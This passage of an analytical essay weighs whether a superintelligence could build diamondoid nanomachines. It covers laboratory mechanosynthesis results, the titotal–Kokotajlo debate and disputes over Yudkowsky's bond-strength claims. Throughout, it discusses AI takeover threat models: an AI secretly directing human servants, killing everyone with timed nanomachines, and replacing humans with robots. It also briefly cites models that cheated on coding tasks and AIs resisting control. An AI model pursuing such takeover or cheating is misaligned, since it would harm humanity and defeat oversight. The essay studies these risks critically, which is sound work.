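The next problem is carrying out enough of these operations at once. On the discussion site Hacker News, gene-h (2026) shared a link to the carbon paper in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*. A commenter called jeremybarton, which is also the name of one of CBN's researchers, replied that basic feasibility was now settled and that the field needed "LOTS of manipulators". The commenter suggested that precise tools might make copies of themselves, or that engineers might start with cruder manipulators made from proteins or folded DNA. Another user, adrian_b, thought any practical application was more than a decade away, because making useful quantities of material would take billions of simultaneous operations.

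Yudkowsky's story begins with mail-order proteins that form the first factory. titotal thought biological nanotechnology, especially with DNA, was the most promising part of the field. Researchers have folded DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot against tumours in mice. Chemists in Britain have also built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up another molecule, moves it and releases it.

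These achievements are relevant to the first stage of the scenario, but titotal doubted that they would help much with the second. A computer-controlled microscope already holds a tip more steadily than a biological machine could, and a biological machine would not stop two tips from sticking together. jeremybarton's comment suggests that biology's advantage is that it can make manipulators in vast numbers, which may answer the first objection but doesn't answer the second.

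Muireall, a commenter on titotal's post, explained that the change of material matters because diamondoid parts are supposed to be stiff enough to do the same thing every time. Softer machinery relies more on molecules drifting into place, each step succeeds only with some probability, and it needs other machinery to repair and recycle its parts. Yudkowsky's first factory would be soft machinery that has to build the stiff kind, a step nobody has demonstrated.

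### Would a superintelligence do better?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, thought the focus on human research missed the point. In a comment on titotal's post, he agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce such machines within a lifetime, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He thought Yudkowsky's failure to guess the right design showed very little, because people in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without knowing how to build an aeroplane.

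Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-replicating, general-purpose diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80 per cent, while titotal put it between 0 and 10 per cent. titotal reasoned that a single unworkable step would make the whole process fail, and that researchers had already found several steps that might be unworkable. With any material allowed, Kokotajlo's estimate rose to 95 per cent. titotal gave more than 95 per cent to the weaker claim that some self-replicator more impressive than bacteria and viruses is possible, but had no idea how much more impressive it could be.

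Kokotajlo, who defended the general idea, put the chance that something like a very powerful nanofactory would appear at 50 per cent, and the chance that it would be diamondoid at 5 per cent. He thought that even if diamondoid was the best material in theory, one that was merely good enough would take far less work. He admitted that he had more or less made up the 50 per cent, and suspected that titotal's numbers were made up in much the same way.

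They also disagreed about what would hold an AI back. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to come up with clever ideas easily. He was unsure whether the limit would be experimental data or the computing power to run simulations. He argued that because nobody knows how much of either the task requires, people should spread their estimates over many orders of magnitude. He thought a million superintelligences could do so much more than humans have done that it might well be enough.

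titotal thought experiments would be the bottleneck. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for systems like these, and even good approximate simulations can take a supercomputer days or weeks. An AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but an AI doing chemistry has to wait for people to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. If it relies on human laboratories, it works at a human pace. If it wants an automated laboratory instead, people have to build one first, which would probably take more than a few years.

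Kokotajlo replied that people could do the physical work while the AI did the thinking. He thought that with "an obedient human nation of servants" the AI might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a few years at most. titotal objected that some of those servants would surely alert the rest of the world, and that an AI able to control their minds would hardly need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo agreed that secrecy would make the work significantly harder, but he had not assumed it. Yudkowsky's story requires secrecy, because nobody in it notices anything until everyone dies, whereas an AI commanding a nation would already be a visible threat.

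Kokotajlo wrote in October 2023 that a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030. titotal called this "a very wild claim" and cited the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, which titotal also considered too optimistic. Cotra had raised that estimate to about 35 per cent in 2022. titotal also guessed that even a million superintelligences working together would not manage to build such machines in a few years.

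CBN's work gives some support to both sides. The team could not tell from calculated bond strengths whether its first tool would leave carbon behind or take it back, and had to try the tool hundreds of times to find out, which is the sort of delay titotal had in mind. But the team then redesigned the tool based on a prediction that a stronger bond would favour removing silicon, and the new tool worked in every reported attempt. A mind that made more predictions that good would need fewer experiments, though it would still need some.

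AI is also starting to do part of the laboratory work. In 2023, AI helped titotal's research mainly with coding and paperwork. Moriarty had suggested that machine learning could also prepare microscope tips and position individual atoms and molecules. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have developed an AI system that manipulates single molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Such a system could speed up the slow, fiddly work that the Nottingham team failed to complete, but people would still have to supply the microscope and the samples.

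## How do Yudkowsky and others defend the example?

Yudkowsky switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria in November 2023 because the old term led people to ask how anyone would build diamond atom by atom. People who read the new wording then questioned whether he understood proteins.

Yudkowsky had already tried it at TED that year, when the host asked how an AI might destroy humanity. He began with persuasion and synthetic biology, then suggested that an AI might skip these and make covalently bonded equivalents of living things. He explained that "static cling" holds folded proteins together in ordinary biology, whereas the replacements would have much stronger bonds.

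In December 2023, titotal traced this claim back some 15 years to one of the Sequences, and objected that proteins are chains of covalent bonds. A protein starts as a string of amino acids joined by covalent bonds, which typically have strengths of hundreds of kilojoules per mole. The string then folds, and hydrogen bonds of about 10 kilojoules per mole hold stretches of it in sheets and coils. The final shape depends on hydrogen bonds, ionic bonds, the tendency of oily parts to avoid water, van der Waals forces of perhaps 0.4 to 4 kilojoules per mole and, in some proteins, covalent bridges between sulphur atoms.

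The forces that hold a protein's fold in place are mostly weak, but van der Waals forces aren't the main ones, and without the covalent chain there would be nothing to fold. Yudkowsky's worst sentence was a comment contrasting human technology, which uses covalent and metallic bonds, with biology, which "sticks to ionic bonds" and static cling. He agreed that this was badly put, because lignin, one of the main components of wood, has covalent links throughout, and he promised to stop using the sentence.

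titotal worried about who would notice such errors. Readers who know chemistry, or who look things up, would decide that Yudkowsky was talking nonsense and leave, while readers who accept anything scientific-sounding would stay. titotal called this a "gullibility filter". The comments gave mixed evidence for it. One reader with a chemistry degree thought Yudkowsky had most likely misunderstood the subject. A computational protein engineer thought the static-cling line was wrong as fact but a good analogy, and had never taken Yudkowsky to mean that proteins lack covalent bonds. titotal later admitted to overstating how many experts would dismiss him, but pointed out that people already driven away wouldn't be on the forum to comment. That is a fair point, and it also means the comments can't show how strong the filter is.

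### The weakest link

Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking about where a material breaks. Steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. He was also trying to counter a belief he thinks comes naturally to people, that living things must be soft to heal and reproduce. If flesh is soft only because of weak bonds, a machine could reproduce and still be hard.

titotal answered that the comparison leaves out the steel. A protein that unfolds when heated can often fold up again as it cools, because the chain has survived. titotal also offered Yudkowsky a replacement in two sentences: proteins are long chains pinned in place by various forces, some of them weak, while Drexler's machines could have dense crystalline structures with no weak links. Yudkowsky doubted that titotal could write something that worked for a general audience, and said that extra detail about proteins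 added nothing to an explanation of how a superintelligence kills people. But the replacement makes his point in about as many words as his own version, and it is true.

titotal's better objection was that weak bonds are useful. An enzyme grips molecules with weak forces, helps them react and lets them go, which is what the simulated diamond tips struggled to do. The organic chemist skillissuer, who checked titotal's article, thought this went slightly too far. Some small catalysts with only covalent bonds do the same job, although they are generally less active and chemists have fewer designs to choose from.

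skillissuer's other correction counted against both sides. titotal had estimated that about 90 per cent of the bonds in one protein sheet were covalent, but such a count says little about strength, because many weak bonds can outdo one strong one. If someone pulls a single long strand out of a bundle of collagen or Kevlar, the strand snaps before it slides free. The hydrogen bonds along its length add up to more than the one covalent bond that breaks. So the weakest kind of bond in a material is not always where it fails, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

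### Wood, bone and diamond

Yudkowsky admitted that bone was a harder case. He believed that the ionic bonds in bone mineral were individually about as strong as the carbon bonds in diamond, so static cling couldn't explain why bone is weaker. He attributed the difference mainly to irregularities and fault lines.

In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the LessWrong writer bhauth examined the rest of Yudkowsky's reply. Wood gets its strength from cellulose fibres set in lignin. The attractions between fibres are weak, but this doesn't matter because the fibres touch over such a large area. Engineers rely on the same effect when they set carbon fibre in epoxy. Diamond cracks easily. bhauth cited diamond films that broke under tensions of 230 to 410 megapascals, and judged that a large diamond might be no stronger in tension than good wood of the same weight.

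One commenter replied that this might not apply to nanotechnology. Materials usually fail far below their theoretical strength because cracks spread from flaws. A builder who controlled the structure at a small enough scale could get close to the theoretical strength, as evolution did with spider silk. Bond strength would then matter.

Yudkowsky also tried to explain why evolution had never made diamond bones. He argued that natural selection can't produce designs that need several changes at once. A wheel and a bearing, for example, are useless without each other, and he knew of only three freely rotating wheels that had evolved, all of them molecular. He thought enzymes that make diamond might similarly need just three things to go right together.

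bhauth listed many more proteins that rotate or contain rotating parts, including some that unwind DNA, and argued that rotation is rare in cells mainly because it is seldom useful. Diamond has a different problem. Its growth involves highly reactive intermediates, which enzymes can't stabilise. The ingredients of bone dissolve in water, and proteins can carry them around.

A commenter objected that enzymes join carbon atoms all the time. bhauth replied that most carbons in diamond have four carbon neighbours, and the fourth is especially hard to attach. Many known reactions work by forming a temporary double bond, which a carbon with three fixed bonds can't form. The commenter conceded that the task would be very hard for enzymes, though perhaps not impossible.

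Yudkowsky's claim about folded proteins is defensible in a narrower form. The protein engineer expected a protein-like molecule held in shape by covalent bonds to work across a wider range of temperatures and solvents than real proteins do. Yudkowsky's general point about evolution is also defensible, since each small step has to be useful enough to persist, while an engineer can change several parts at once. But chemistry explains the lack of diamond bones better than evolution's limits do. In Yudkowsky's scenario, mail-order proteins have to build the first hard parts, so if enzymes can't make diamond, the first factory needs a different material or a way to place atoms mechanically.

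Several readers wondered why strength mattered so much. Parasites already get through flesh, and people can make very strong materials but can't kill everyone with them.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still write that folded proteins are mostly held together by "the molecular equivalent of static cling", meaning van der Waals forces. They now also mention the covalent backbone, the sulphur bridges and lignin, and they attribute diamond's advantage over wood to the density and regularity of its bonds.

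### What kind of lower bound?

Yudkowsky doesn't need to win all of these arguments, because he offers the machines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and another design might work if one fails.

The supplement illustrates this with an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998, apparently the same idea Yudkowsky mentioned at TED. Freitas calculated that a micron-wide vessel made of diamond or corundum, the mineral in sapphires, could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might not work. But they argue that its failure wouldn't rule out an artificial cell hundreds of times better than blood, just as the failed flying machines of the seventeenth century didn't show that aeroplanes were impossible.

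Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is AlphaFold 2, which largely solved protein structure prediction, a problem that critics had expected to be too hard even for a superintelligence. But AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, so it is poor evidence that an AI could do without experiments.

Kokotajlo made a broader version of the argument, telling titotal that the same reasoning in 1600 would have dismissed cars, flying machines and thinking machines. titotal replied that a person in 1600 who put these at least a century away would have been right, and that for every idea that changed the world, a hundred others proved unworkable or too expensive. Kokotajlo answered that a sceptic in 1600 would have projected the slow progress of the time forward and said 5,000 years. The world economy doubled about every 600 years at that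 time, and now doubles about every 20. titotal thought this argument made more sense, but would never have made a confident forecast 5,000 years ahead.

Neither of them could settle whether diamondoid machines would succeed as aeroplanes did or fail like other technologies. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal points out that a technology isn't inevitable just because nobody has proved it impossible. A lower bound on what an AI could do requires a reason to think the AI could actually develop the technology.

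Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason for part of this, since algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, often in less than a day. Machines of that general kind are therefore certainly possible. But algae don't make computers or kill everyone, so for more powerful machines the supplement relies on Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Yudkowsky and Soares call Drexler's calculations conservative because he chose designs that were easy to analyse rather than those that would perform best. For instance, he considered computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones.

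That makes the calculations conservative about how well the machines would perform, but the dispute is about whether anyone could build them. Freitas's estimate of how fast the machines could black out the sky has a similar mismatch. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the radiation assumption that Yudkowsky criticised in 2000 to *Nanosystems*. Because Freitas's assumptions erred in different directions, they conclude that his result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and that the true minimum might be three hours or 30 days.

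They also acknowledge that an early superintelligence might be unable to build a machine that physics allows, though their "best guess" is that it could work out how. They may be right, but this is a forecast, and calling it a lower bound makes it sound more certain than it is.

Kokotajlo's version is easier to defend. He spoke of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" and didn't care whether it was diamondoid. titotal strongly preferred this wording, though not the forecast that went with it. Kokotajlo added that if nanotechnology took a million superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over. His conclusion then requires only that some method of takeover works, whether or not it involves nanotechnology.

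### Could anything count against it?

If a claim would stand even if all its examples were wrong, it may be impossible to test. The best-known charge of this kind against Yudkowsky is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work. They argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems.

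But the theory they mean is about AIs' motives. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and they cite cases such as a chatbot that turned antisemitic and models that cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are human and rare. They don't discuss nanotechnology, so their essay can't be cited for or against the diamondoid machines.

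Barnett and colleagues' argument about gradual progress is more relevant. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, much as Microsoft is neither a simple tool nor a threat to civilisation. If so, people would probably see clumsy takeover attempts before a competent one. Yudkowsky's example starts after that stage, with an AI that can already take over.

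One commenter under the essay thought it silly to demand empirical evidence for risks that follow logically from what a future system could do. In a separate exchange on LessWrong, a critic argued that someone who predicts an asteroid strike should be able to say beforehand where in the sky to look. Someone replied that people who expected powerful AI agents had made predictions that others could test against the view that such agents were far off. The person added that neither this group nor people who expected the same agents to be harmless had made predictions that would distinguish between their two views.

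This is a reasonable defence against the charge of special pleading, but it makes the lower-bound argument hard to disprove. Finding one workable method would prove that such a method exists, but ruling out 50 would not prove that none does. Many respectable claims are like this, such as the claim that some disease has a cure, and people still lose confidence in them as the promising candidates fail. Yudkowsky presented the machines as a method that even he could think of. If they turned out to be impossible, he should be less confident that a superintelligence would find something at least as good, though perhaps not by much.

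Researchers can also test parts of the argument now. CBN's experiments tested whether a tool could release carbon where its operator wanted it. Researchers can also measure how many experiments an AI needs before a new molecule works, and whether that number falls as AIs improve.

### Less exotic scenarios

Several people who shared Yudkowsky's fears advised him to choose another example. One suggested engineered pandemics, which audiences had received better and which needed little beyond existing biology. Another preferred a story in which the AI spares a few people to run its machines. This person reported that listeners found it less like science fiction, but had tried it on fewer than ten people.

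Yudkowsky objected that a pandemic wouldn't give the AI an industry of its own to replace the people it killed. He also feared that listeners would imagine a film in which humans beat the disease and hunt down the AI, when his point was that humans would simply fall over dead.

The discussion then turned to whether an AI could manage with ordinary robots. Yudkowsky denied that a moderately intelligent AI could rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, but he thought a superintelligence probably could. If he is right, the AI doesn't need diamondoid machines to outlive us, and he could have used the more familiar example of ordinary robots.

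A commenter under *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* took the same view, arguing that people are likely to fill homes and factories with robots anyway, and an AI could wait until there were enough of them. Nanotechnology adds speed and secrecy, because an AI that could grow its own industry might act sooner and with less warning. Another commenter, faul_sname, replied that people wanted evidence for exactly this shortcut. faul_sname also argued that the shortcut matters in practice, because measures that would stop a sudden takeover have little in common with those that would stop people from slowly losing control.

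Yudkowsky and Soares had moved towards this advice by 2025. The middle part of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of a takeover by an AI called Sable, which they deliberately gave no general ability to build things atom by atom. They write in the book's supplement that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument" and that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even without it. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky was still using the example in 2026.

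The supplement nevertheless contains nearly all of the old scenario. Its machines live on sunlight and air, spread unnoticed and kill almost everyone at once when a timer runs out. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least that powerful.
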